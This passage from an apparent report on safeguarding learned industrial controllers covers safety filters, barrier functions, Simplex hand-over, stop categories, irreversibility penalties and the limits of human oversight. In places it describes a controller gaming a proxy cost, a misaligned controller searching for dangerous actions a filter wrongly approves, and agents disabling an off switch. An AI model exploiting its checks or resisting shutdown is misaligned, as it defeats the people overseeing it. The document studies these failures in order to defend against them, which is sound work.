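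Engineers at a real plant don't have such a list. Even the 83 constraints in the cooling trials covered only the problems that someone had thought of. A cost is also a proxy, so a policy can exploit it just as it can exploit a reward. Suppose the reactor's cost counts the minutes in which a sensor reads above 80 °C, and the sensor takes one reading a minute. Brief spikes between readings add nothing to the cost, and neither do weeks at 79.9 °C, even if they ruin the catalyst. A minute at 95 °C adds the same amount as a minute at 81 °C, so the cost doesn't train the policy to choose the milder violation.

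Constraints work best against hazards that engineers know about and can measure, such as excessive pressure or temperature. They help much less when the problem is a missing measurement. In the invented building, enforcing a limit on total electricity use would have required a meter on the fans, and with that meter the engineers could have corrected the reward instead.

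## Can a separate safeguard correct a learned controller while it runs?

Training can teach a controller to respect limits, but it rarely guarantees that the controller will. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in guarantees for reinforcement learning that works without a model of the machine. Engineers can place a safety filter between the controller and the machine to check each proposed action while the machine runs, and change or block the unsafe ones. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), the aim is to enforce hard limits while leaving the controller free to optimise its task whenever possible. The main filter designs differ in the information they require about the machine.

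### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a machine may approach a dangerous state, and the limit tightens as the danger gets closer. Take a water tank 10 metres high, with a learned controller that chooses the rate u, in metres per minute, at which the level rises. With a factor of 0.5 per minute, the filter requires

u ≤ 0.5 × (10 − level)

At 5 metres this allows up to 2.5 metres a minute, so the filter seldom changes the controller's command. At 9.5 metres it allows only 0.25, so the filter reduces a command of 0.8 metres a minute to 0.25. If the controller keeps commanding more than the filter allows, the remaining gap halves about every 1.4 minutes but never reaches zero.

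The filter needs an accurate model of how each action changes the machine. This rule assumes that the level rises at exactly the chosen rate, which is wrong if the factory stops drawing water. It also assumes frequent checks. If the software checked only every three minutes, a rate of 0.25 metres per minute would add 0.75 metres before the next check, when only 0.5 metres remain. *Physical AI* describes designs that avoid this problem, in which a fast protective layer checks the actions that a slower policy proposes.

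A safety filter that changes each action as little as possible can still interfere more than necessary over a whole run, because a small correction now may prevent a large one later. Autenrieb and Spiller (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, trained a neural network to estimate future corrections so that the filter could take them into account. In a simulated collision-avoidance problem with 100 starting positions, this cut total correction by about half while still respecting the safety limits.

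A filter can also keep a machine safe while preventing it from finishing its task. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filtered system may circle endlessly or settle somewhere nobody intended. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) describes how a robot can stall when it heads straight for an obstacle, because the filter reduces its forward movement to zero instead of steering it around.

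### A sensor that reads half a metre low

Now suppose the tank's level sensor reads 0.5 metres low. The filter calculates its limit from the reading, so it allows too much.

| True level | Reading | Rate the filter allows | Rate the rule should allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 m | 8.5 m | 0.75 m/min | 0.50 m/min |
| 9.5 m | 9.0 m | 0.50 m/min | 0.25 m/min |
| 10.0 m | 9.5 m | 0.25 m/min | 0 |

If the controller keeps requesting 0.8 metres a minute, the water goes from 9.5 metres to the brim in about 83 seconds. The reading can't rise above 9.5 metres, so the filter keeps letting water in. The tank overflows even though every check passes and the log shows half a metre to spare.

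Engineers can allow for the error by replacing the 10 in the formula with 9.5, but this wastes half a metre of storage whenever the sensor is right. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues developed a general method for this in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) and tried it on a Segway that used a stereo camera to estimate its state. But *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) notes that such functions can be difficult or impossible to find, especially as the error grows. An allowance also protects only against errors no larger than engineers expected.

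### Predictive safety filters

The barrier rule can also fail because it doesn't account for the time the valve takes to close. Suppose the tank is filling at 0.8 metres a minute and the valve closes steadily over five minutes. The level rises another two metres in that time, and the rule doesn't intervene until 8.4 metres, which is too late.

A predictive safety filter looks further ahead. Before it allows an action, it calculates whether the machine could still reach a safe state afterwards without breaking a limit. If so, it allows the action and stores that escape plan. If not, it carries out the plan it stored last time. With a check every 15 seconds, the tank's filter would work like this:

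1. At 7.7 metres, another 15 seconds of filling would bring the level to 7.9. Closing the valve from there would end at 9.9, so the filter allows it and stores the plan.
2. At 7.9 metres, another 15 seconds would bring the level to 8.1. Closing from there would end at 10.1, so the filter refuses and starts closing the valve immediately. The water stops at 9.9 metres.

If the machine starts with a valid plan and the model is right, the filter always has a plan to fall back on. But the filter needs a model that stays accurate several minutes ahead, a limit on the model's error, and a state in which the machine can safely remain.

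A simple safe state helps a safeguard a great deal. In the simulated driving tasks of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a stopped car is known to be safe, and a filter that simulated the manoeuvre before allowing each action had no violations. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of the danger, reduced violations but had no formal guarantee.

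### Shields built from formal rules

Some hazards come from the order of actions rather than from a level or a speed. A shield enforces rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for expressing conditions such as "never" and "not until". *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) explains that shields monitor or correct unsafe actions while a system runs.

Suppose a pump must never run against a closed outlet, and it takes ten seconds to stop. Even switching off the pump and closing the outlet at the same moment would break the rule, because the pump would still be running. Software can rule out such actions in advance by working backwards from every forbidden state and removing any action that could lead there. The shield then blocks the command to close the outlet until ten seconds after the pump is switched off.

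Engineers have to give the shield its rules and a description of everything that can happen in each state, including what operators might do. This soon becomes unmanageable, since 20 valves that are either open or closed have about a million combinations. Engineers therefore simplify the description, and the shield can't protect against a hazard that the simplified version leaves out.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

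The Simplex architecture replaces the whole controller when there is danger, instead of correcting single actions. *GURU* (2026) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. The architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller runs the machine.

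*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety, so it can be simple enough to verify. On the tank, it could be a few lines of code that close the inlet.

The hard part is deciding when to switch, which requires working out the states from which the simple controller can still recover. With the five-minute valve, switching at 8.4 metres is too late even if the simple controller works perfectly. Switching at 5 metres would be safe but would leave much of the tank unused.

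The cooling systems at Google and in the Trane trials use a similar arrangement, in which conventional rules take over from the AI. Gamble and Gao list the violation of a safety constraint as one trigger for the switch at Google, where the software smooths the transfer to avoid sudden changes. A strict Simplex monitor would switch before the violation. Switching afterwards is acceptable where slightly warm water does little harm, but it would be too late to prevent a tank from overflowing.

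### Results on real machines

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial closest to ordinary production, in which a two-armed robot was installed without a fence on an electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea. Learned controllers inserted and soldered cables, while a separate neural network used laser scans to detect anything nearby. The robot slowed to 70 per cent of its normal speed when something entered an outer zone and stopped when something entered the inner one.

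The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, repeatedly slowing or stopping as workers brought parts. Each motor took an average of 159 seconds, excluding safety pauses and slowdowns. The whole run averaged about 172 seconds a motor, so interruptions of all kinds added about 8 per cent. Kim and colleagues all work for Neuromeka, the robot's maker, and describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. The monitor is also a learned component, so unfamiliar conditions could affect it too.

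*CarryOn* (2026) tested a robot that had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. When researchers added an obstacle, the robot completed none of 20 attempts without a collision. With a filter that checked the geometry of its movements, it completed all 20.

The same filter did less well in a harder simulated test. With the model OpenVLA-OFT, the robot broke a limit in 17.2 per cent of runs and finished its task without a violation in only 14.8 per cent. In the remaining 68 per cent, it broke no limit but didn't finish. A robot can therefore have a low violation rate while achieving very little. *MANIGUARD* (2026) counts robots that never start the task separately because they would otherwise score as safe.

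Two other hardware tests give an idea of how strongly filters intervene and how well they work:

- In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a person tried to race a real vehicle around an oval track. The filter slowed it before the bends and changed the driver's steering command by up to 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees.
- *ORN-CBF* (2025) tested learned barrier functions on a small wheeled robot. They succeeded in every run, while the predictive controllers used for comparison succeeded in 20 to 70 per cent.

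Evidence from buildings is at an earlier stage. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL controller for the cooling valves of 104 units in a hotel. Since September 2026 it has run in shadow mode, calculating commands without sending them to the valves. A fixed rule, which training can't change, limits each valve to moving at most ten percentage points every five minutes. The rule altered the controller's commands by 5.6 points on average. Because the valves never received the commands, the trial can't show how the rule would affect comfort or energy use.

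Most of these tests involve obstacles that a camera or laser can detect, and they are good evidence that filters can prevent collisions. None involves a hazardous chemical process, so the tests are weak evidence about whether filters would work on chemical reactors.

### Why plants keep the last safeguard separate

A safety filter often uses the same sensors as the controller it checks and may run on the same computer, while a safety instrumented system has its own sensors and computer. The 61508 Association's guide for plant owners, *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), gives several reasons for this separation. Separation reduces the number of faults that can disable control and protection together, improves security, makes the safety system easier to test and assess, and lets engineers change the control system without touching the safety system.

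Plants already change their control systems far more often than their safety systems. Learned controllers change even more often, and the newest version of the hotel controller is designed to retrain every night. If that controller shared software with the safety system, engineers would have to show after each update that the safety system still worked.

A safeguard can fail to act if it shares a faulty sensor with the controller. Suppose a 10-metre tank has a trip that shuts the inlet at 9.8 metres, but the shared sensor reads half a metre low. The trip would act only at a true level of 10.3 metres, so the tank would overflow first.

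The effect on reliability is large even if sensor faults are uncommon. Suppose the trip fails on 1 demand in 100 for reasons of its own, and one dangerous overfill in ten starts with a faulty level sensor. A trip that shares the sensor fails in all of those cases and in 1 per cent of the others:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The safeguard now fails on about 11 demands in 100. A second copy of the same software would have the same faults, which *GURU* describes as the main concern about shared failures of digital controls in nuclear plants. HSE recommends comparing the protective sensor's readings with the control sensor's, which can reveal a drift that neither would show alone.

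Both kinds of protection failed at a fuel depot at Buncefield, north of London, in December 2005, in an accident that did not involve AI. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a tank's gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. while petrol was still flowing in. Three alarms depended on that gauge, so none could sound. A separate switch should have closed the valves, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. Petrol began to spill at 5.37, and the vapour exploded soon after six, injuring more than 40 people.

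The gauge system could also have compared the tank's intended and actual movements and raised an alarm if they differed. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found that nobody appeared to have set up this alarm correctly for that tank. The third recommendation in the Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* was for independent, automatic overflow prevention.

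### How an optimiser wears down protection

Even a separate safeguard sometimes fails, so the risk also depends on how often the plant needs it:

accidents per year = demands per year × chance of failure on each demand

Suppose the safeguard fails on 1 demand in 100. With one demand every ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000 a year. With one demand a year, it is 1 × 0.01, or 1 in 100 a year. Accidents become ten times as likely even though the safeguard is as reliable as before.

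A learned controller can cause this change without making a mistake, because the most profitable settings are often close to a limit. For example, a fuller tank stores more water pumped with cheap night-time electricity. Suppose the tank's highest level each day follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. Raising the average daily peak by about 14 centimetres would then increase demands on the safeguard from one every ten years to one a year.

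The plant's records would look excellent, because costs would fall and the trip would probably work each time. Even with a 1 in 100 chance of an accident each year, the plant would have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Its managers would learn more from counting how often the trip acts than from those records.

HSE expects companies to design control systems so that their failures don't place unexpected demands on the protection system. It doesn't accept a claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. It treats a learning system in direct control of a process as novel, so the company has to assess its risks specifically. For an optimiser, that assessment should include the demands the optimiser places on the protection system while working normally.

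People weaken safeguards in the same way. Control room staff at Buncefield had a practice of "working to alarms", which meant that they routinely relied on an alarm intended for exceptional situations to alert them when a tank was nearly full.

A policy can also come to depend on a safety filter. In simulated tests, *CBF-RL* (2025) found that a policy trained only with a filter performed well with it but much worse without it. Adding a reward for safe behaviour during training produced a policy that could reach its goal even with the filter removed. Training without the filter can cause problems too. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy that had not adapted to its filter received less reward and seemed to propose more unsafe actions.

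Records of what the machine did can hide a controller's dependence on its safeguard. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) scored controllers for a simulated building before and after a safety filter corrected their actions. A rule-based controller's violation score was 0.736 before filtering and 0.302 after, so the filtered results made a very unsafe controller look ordinary. Plants therefore need to log both the actions a controller proposes and the ones the machine carries out.

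Owners may also choose to run the plant closer to its limits. When Gamble and Gao described Google's system in 2018, they expected to save more energy by widening the AI's permitted range as the technology matured. More experience can justify that, but owners have to recalculate how often the plant will need its safeguards each time they widen the range.

### Does a good filter make alignment unimportant?

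A separate safeguard can arguably correct a learned controller while it runs, because a filter blocks a dangerous action whether it comes from a wrong objective, unfamiliar conditions or a programming error. If the tank's model and sensor are accurate and the valve responds, the barrier rule prevents an overflow even if the controller is rewarded for causing one.

A separate safeguard can't be relied on for hazards that nobody has listed or that the machine can't sense. HSE's guidance bases safety functions on a study of the plant's hazards, so a hazard missing from the study gets no protection. The Trane trials showed that a complete list is hard to write even for a cooling plant.

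The hotel controller shows how a wrong objective can do harm within the limits. Ali and colleagues removed a bonus for using less energy than a target, because a controller could have earned it by keeping a valve closed while the rooms became uncomfortable. Correcting the reward was a better solution than relying on the safeguards. Their limit of ten percentage points per step would only have slowed the valve's closing, since a fully open valve could still close in 50 minutes. Another rule takes a unit off AI control, but only when its measured violation rate reaches 60 per cent.

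In the motor factory, the safety monitor checked for people and objects. Two of the 324 cable insertions failed because the learned software registered too early that the cable was in place. The monitor couldn't have prevented these failures, and workers found them during quality checks.

Learned filters may eventually cover more hazards. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) presents one for dangers that are hard to express as a formula. In a simulated driving task, the unfiltered policy avoided collisions in 41 per cent of runs. The new filter's corrections were 45 per cent smaller than those of a comparable filter that used a different rule for intervening. But a filter that learns from the same kind of data as the controller may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions.

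Alignment also affects how well the filter works. Suppose a filter wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions. A controller that rarely proposes such actions will almost never get one through. But a controller with a bad objective might consider 100,000 dangerous actions, and the filter would approve about 100 of them. The controller could then choose the approved action that earns the most reward. Tests with a well-behaved controller would not reveal this problem.

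A filter is therefore most valuable for a few well-understood hazards, such as overflow, excess pressure and collisions, where it gives stronger protection than training alone. It helps much less when a warehouse robot has to carry a crate of open solvent tins past a heater. A collision filter would keep the crate from touching the heater, but it could not keep the fumes away without data on what the crate contained.

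## Which actions cannot be undone, and when is stopping unsafe?

Most of the safeguards described so far put the machine in a state where it can stay until help arrives. On the water tank, that means closing the inlet. Other processes keep changing after the controller stops sending commands, and stopping some of them is irreversible.

### How long does a mistake stay reversible?

An action counts as irreversible if restoring the earlier condition would take more time or money than the owners allow. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) presents simulated tests in which the researchers can adjust how hard a mistake is to undo. In one, a robot may tape a box shut before packing it, using tape that ranges from easily peeled to permanent. In another, an item falls into a gap that neither of two robot arms can reach. A person could pick it up in seconds, so the mistake is irreversible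 only for the robots.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, turn the time limit into a definition:

reversibility of an action within K steps = highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the earlier state within K steps

With one step every five minutes, K = 12 allows an hour to undo an action. The definition leaves out cost, so an action counts as reversible even if undoing it is expensive.

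Some actions are permanent at once, such as releasing a load from a crane. Others become permanent after a delay, during which the controller or an operator can still correct them. Chemical reactors that produce their own heat are a dangerous example, because the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. Suppose a reactor at 80 °C produces 100 kW of heat, and this doubles with every 10 °C. Its cooling system can remove at most 200 kW. With the cooling off, 100 kW warms the contents by 1 °C a minute. If a controller switches the cooling off, this happens:

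| Minutes without cooling | Temperature | Heat produced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 °C | 100 kW |
| 5 | 86 °C | 153 kW |
| 7.2 | 90 °C | 200 kW |
| 10 | 97 °C | 326 kW |

After 7.2 minutes, full cooling can no longer bring the temperature down. If the cooling takes two minutes to restart, the controller must order it within 5.2 minutes. A controller that acts every five minutes, like the one in the Trane trials, would have one chance to correct its mistake. At five minutes, the temperature would be only six degrees above normal, which might not set off an alarm.

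A furnace full of molten glass can lose its heating for a while and recover, but if the glass solidifies, the owners may have to break it out and repair the lining. Doing nothing while the heating is off can therefore be an irreversible choice.

### Three ways to stop a machine

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors is cut immediately |
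| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power is cut |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on |

In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it is still. The company uses category 0 when the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. A category 1 stop would be a poor choice after such a fault because it needs a working control system.

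Cutting the power is widely accepted as a last resort because most machines come to rest without it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that manufacturers can have this kind of stop certified to high safety levels for fixed arms and driverless vehicles. A walking humanoid falls over when its power is cut. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which depends on the robot's control policy, and there is no certified way to reach it yet. The policy that just failed may therefore also have to keep the robot upright, and the stop would then lack the independence from the controller that makes a safety instrumented system valuable.

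*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains a separate policy for stopping a humanoid robot and estimates whether that policy could bring the robot to a stable stand from its current position. If so, the stopping policy takes over. Otherwise the robot switches to a damping mode, in which its motors resist movement as it falls. The estimate doesn't depend on which policy was running before, so engineers could in principle replace the walking policy without retraining the stopping policy. But the stopping policy is also learned, so it can fail in conditions it was not trained for.

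Each process needs its own safe state, and the best one is often a form of continued operation:

| Process | Effect of cutting all power | Time until permanent | Safer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-heating reactor | Cooling pumps stop | Minutes | Feed closed, cooling on |
| Glass furnace | Contents solidify | Hours or longer | Low heat |
| Load on an electromagnet | Load drops | None | Load on the ground |
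| Walking humanoid | Robot falls | About a second | Standing or sitting still |

Good mechanical design can make a power cut safer. When the power fails, a spring can close a crane's brake so that it holds its load, or open a valve to let coolant through. But a hanging load is only temporarily safe, since somebody still has to lower it. One of two 2026 surveys called *Physical AI* recommends securing the object or reducing stored energy before stopping in such cases. It adds that a machine should not resume normal work without evidence that the original problem is gone.

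The other survey, also called *Physical AI*, treats reaching a safe state, restoring the conditions for the task and resuming the task as separate steps. A reactor can be cool and stable even though its batch is ruined. Which state is safe also depends on what has just happened. It was unsafe for the Cruise taxi to pull over, for example, because a woman was trapped underneath it.

### Exits from half-finished actions

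A machine may also have to stop when nothing is wrong with it. An operator might cancel a job, or a robot's permission to work in an area might expire while it is carrying something. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out that interrupting a physical action midway can create new risks. Engineers therefore need to approve a safe way to end the action at each stage.

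Suppose a robot arm moves a hot casting from a press to a cooling rack. These could be its approved exits:

- Before it grips the casting, it backs away.
- In the first half of the move, it returns the casting to the press if the press is still open.
- In the second half, it finishes the move and releases the casting on the rack.

In the third exit, the robot keeps moving after it has lost permission to do the job. The engineers have to authorise that movement and set its time limit in advance. Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes lost permission from a hazard, since an action can be safe and still be unauthorised. If a person steps between the arm and the rack, the robot needs a protective stop, whatever the exit plan requires.

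Plants may already have some safe ways to stop partway through a job. PackML, a standard for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, provide states such as "held" and "aborted", and many valves default to a set position when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking how much of the work these measures cover. They may not suit a language-model planner that generates its own order of steps, because nobody knew in advance what the half-finished stages would be.

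The article's proposed test is to withdraw permission at random points and compare what the machine does with the approved plan. Random timing helps because engineers tend to interrupt a machine at convenient moments, such as between jobs. Suppose the casting robot has a 20-second cycle and its exit fails only during the half second when its gripper is partly open. A random interruption has a 2.5 per cent chance of hitting that window. Twenty tests would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding the fault, and 100 tests about 92 per cent. It also makes sense to test at moments engineers already suspect.

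The test should also measure how long the order to stop takes to reach the motors. Blocking a vision-language-action model's next batch of movements, for example, doesn't stop the robot from finishing the current one. If an arm moves at one metre a second and the order takes half a second to arrive, the arm travels another 50 centimetres. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording this delay, who approved the exit, and what permission the machine had throughout.

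### Continue, stop or slow down?

There are often options besides stopping or carrying on. Suppose a furnace starts giving odd temperature readings. Running it at full output carries a 2 per cent chance of a $20 million accident. Stopping it costs $0.2 million in lost production and carries a 1 per cent chance of $10 million in damage from solidified contents. Running it slowly costs $0.1 million and carries a 0.5 per cent chance of the same $20 million accident.

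| Choice | Certain cost | Expected accident cost | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0 | 2% × $20m = $0.4m | $0.4m |
| Stop | $0.2m | 1% × $10m = $0.1m | $0.3m |
| Run slowly | $0.1m | 0.5% × $20m = $0.1m | $0.2m |

Running slowly has the lowest expected loss. A safeguard that could only allow or block full operation would miss it.

The result depends heavily on the 0.5 per cent, which is hard to estimate for a rare accident. If the true figure is 1 per cent, running slowly costs as much as stopping. At 1.5 per cent it costs as much as continuing. Suppose the engineers can only give ranges: 1 to 4 per cent for continuing, 0.5 to 1.5 per cent for stopping and 0.1 to 3 per cent for running slowly. The expected losses are then:

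| Choice | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0.20m | $0.80m |
| Stop | $0.25m | $0.35m |
| Run slowly | $0.12m | $0.70m |

An owner who wants to limit the worst case would now stop the furnace, because the consequences of stopping are better understood. An owner who could not survive a $20 million loss might stop it even with the original figures. If people could be hurt, comparing averages in dollars isn't enough.

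Running slowly leaves the operators able to stop later, an advantage the table leaves out. This helps only if they use the time to find out more, for example by checking the temperature with a second instrument. They should also be wary of the controller's own probabilities, since whatever unfamiliar condition caused the odd readings may have made its estimates wrong too.

### Penalising actions that close off options

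Nobody can work out such a table for every action a controller might take. Some reinforcement learning researchers have therefore looked for a general measure of irreversibility that a controller could apply by itself. Most of their tests use simple simulated worlds.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward when an action makes other states harder to reach. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if the trip takes many steps, and 0 if the trip is impossible. The penalty compares the current state with a baseline:

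penalty = average over all states of (reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state), counting only losses

The relative reachability measure averages over all states, so it penalizes an agent more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases. In a small grid world, an agent with the simpler measure irreversibly pushed a box into a corner, while the agent with relative reachability took a longer route that avoided this.

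The choice of baseline matters just as much. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, which would have been irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from the belt to earn its reward, then put the vase back so that it broke, as it would have without the agent. Comparing the effects over time of each action with those of doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

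A working plant makes irreversible changes on purpose, such as turning raw materials into products. Comparing the plant with its starting state would penalise all of these changes, and might reward a controller for stopping the conveyor. A better baseline is what would have happened if the controller had done nothing, but "doing nothing" can be hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing, so spilling coffee in it carries no penalty. Similarly, if doing nothing in the self-heating reactor meant leaving the cooling off, the batch would be lost anyway, so a controller could ruin it without penalty.

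The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is about a trillion pairs for the 20 valves in the earlier shield example. The researchers chose the penalty's weight by checking a hidden score that measured what the designers really wanted, and a plant has no such score.

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start from the example of a factory robot with a faulty reward. If it breaks expensive equipment, correcting the reward afterwards doesn't help. They give the agent a set of extra goals and measure how much each action changes its ability to achieve them:

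penalty = sum over the extra goals of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The scale keeps the penalty comparable between situations, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The extra goals can be random because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, and five were enough in one of the tests. The full method passed all five grid-world tests, which included not bumping into a person and not disabling an off switch. An ordinary learning agent failed three of them. A version that compared only the next step failed the off-switch test because its comparison missed the shutdown, which came one step later.

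The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages an agent from disabling its off switch. In a plant, it could also discourage useful changes such as starting a second production line. With λ above 1, the test agents never reached their goal. They learned the value of the extra goals through thousands of episodes of random exploration, which a plant could allow only in a simulator.

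*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ during operation, using the conformal methods described earlier. The resulting guarantee covers the long-run rate of bad outcomes, so it suits small, frequent harms better than a single event that destroys the plant.

### Learning which changes run only one way

Grinsztajn and colleagues use past experience to estimate whether a change can be reversed. They train a neural network to predict which of two observations, shown in random order, came first. If the network predicts the order with near certainty, the change is probably irreversible, like a glass breaking. Predictions near chance suggest that the change probably happens in both directions, like the swing of a pendulum, which looks normal when a film of it is played in reverse. A controller can then reject any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold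 and try another.

In a simulation, this filter let a policy that chose actions at random balance a pole on a cart apparently indefinitely, in a test capped at 50,000 steps. Two standard learned controllers lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The network had trained only on random attempts, which lasted 20 steps on average. In another task, an agent learned to cross a garden without ever spoiling the grass by stepping on it.

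A network that judges whether actions are reversible from the order in which events usually happen can mistake operators' habits for physical limits. If operators always start pump A before pump B, the network may judge starting pump B irreversible, although anyone could switch it off. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) criticises the method for this, for using one threshold everywhere, and for using a fixed time window that misses slow ways to reverse an action. The paper's alternative returns the agent to its previous state after a bad move. This cut falls by over 99.8 per cent in a simple cliff-walking game, but a real reactor has no command that restores its previous state.

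A detector that relies on the order of observations can also make the opposite error. When an object has fallen to the floor and lies still, every observation looks the same, so the detector can't learn anything from their order. Shaik and Venkataraman show that such a detector can't distinguish an object at rest from one that is permanently lost.

### Learning the way back

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies together. One does the task and the other returns everything to the start. Before each action, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover afterwards:

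allow the action only if estimated reset value > chosen minimum

If the reset earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, this value is the probability of getting back. When it is too low, the reset policy takes over. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the method eventually matched ordinary training while using half as many manual resets. For a simulated running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many.

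Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

Shaik and Venkataraman gradually enlarged a trap that a simulated robot could not escape. At the largest size, almost every run using *Leave no Trace* or similar methods ended inside it. No runs ended there when the researchers made the same trap escapable, so the difficulty of the route did not cause the failures. Their own safeguard, which predicts whether the robot can still recover, reduced the share of trapped runs from 63 per cent to zero with a small trap but made almost no difference with a large one.

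In a test with a simulated robot arm, the safeguard predicted very accurately when a sliding cube would fall off a table. But the arm couldn't reach around to block the cube, and in the hardest setting the cube fell in 95 per cent of runs, with or without the safeguard. Even perfect knowledge of which states were recoverable didn't help. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent calls for a reset when it judges its state irreversible. This reduces wasted training time, but in the reactor the call would come after the last chance to restart the cooling.

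For a plant that never returns to an earlier state, engineers could instead use these methods to check whether the process can still reach any one of several approved safe states in time. For the reactor, they would check whether it can still reach a cool standby, however much of the batch has already reacted. The humanoid stopping method similarly accepts any stable standing position. Engineers still have to choose the safe states, but that list is much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong.

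## How should people oversee machines whose actions cannot be undone?

A controller that acts every five minutes, like the one in the Trane trials, makes 288 decisions a day. Spending two minutes checking each one would take a person 9.6 hours, which is longer than most shifts. Two minutes is also very little time to check a decision that sets 12 numbers from 50 measurements.

Guidance on alarms suggests a more realistic figure. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. At ten minutes each, the controller's 288 daily decisions would take 48 hours, enough to occupy two people around the clock. An article hosted by the automation company Emerson gives a looser target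 of fewer than 288 alarms per operator per day. Approving the controller's decisions would use up that whole allowance, leaving none for real alarms.

### Does an operator have time to act?

Engineers call the time between a deviation and the harm it leads to the process safety time. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, recommends that operators finish diagnosing and correcting a problem within half of it. That half should be longer than five minutes if they can do everything from the control room, and longer than ten if someone has to go out into the plant. The process therefore has to allow more than 10 or 20 minutes in total. Few of the fast examples in earlier sections do:

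| Process | Time before harm | Half of that | Enough for the control room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-heating reactor, cooling off | 7.2 minutes | 3.6 minutes | No |
| Water tank, filling too fast | 3.3 minutes | 1.7 minutes | No |
| Glass furnace, heating off | Hours | Hours | Yes |

The reactor is worse than it looks in the table, because an operator can respond only after the alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds after five minutes, at 86 °C, the operator has about 12 seconds to order the cooling back on.

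An operator can be a safeguard when there is enough time to respond. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets companies count a response to an alarm as reducing a risk by up to a factor of ten, provided the documentation, training and testing are more thorough than for ordinary alarms. A company that claims more has to treat the alarm and the operator as a safety instrumented system. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies count no risk reduction from operators, while others assume a factor of 100.

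Bridges adds that an operator whose mistake started a problem can't count as protection against it, since the tiredness or missing information that caused the mistake may still be there. For the same reason, an operator who has just approved a controller's action is a poor safeguard against that action's effects.

### Why watching is weak protection

Even in a slow process, somebody has to notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring them to log the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect the problem, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

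Good control can also hide a fault. When a control loop makes up for a fouled heat exchanger by opening the coolant valve further, an operator who watches only the temperature gets no warning until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system also monitor unusual movements, which here would mean unusual movements of the valve.

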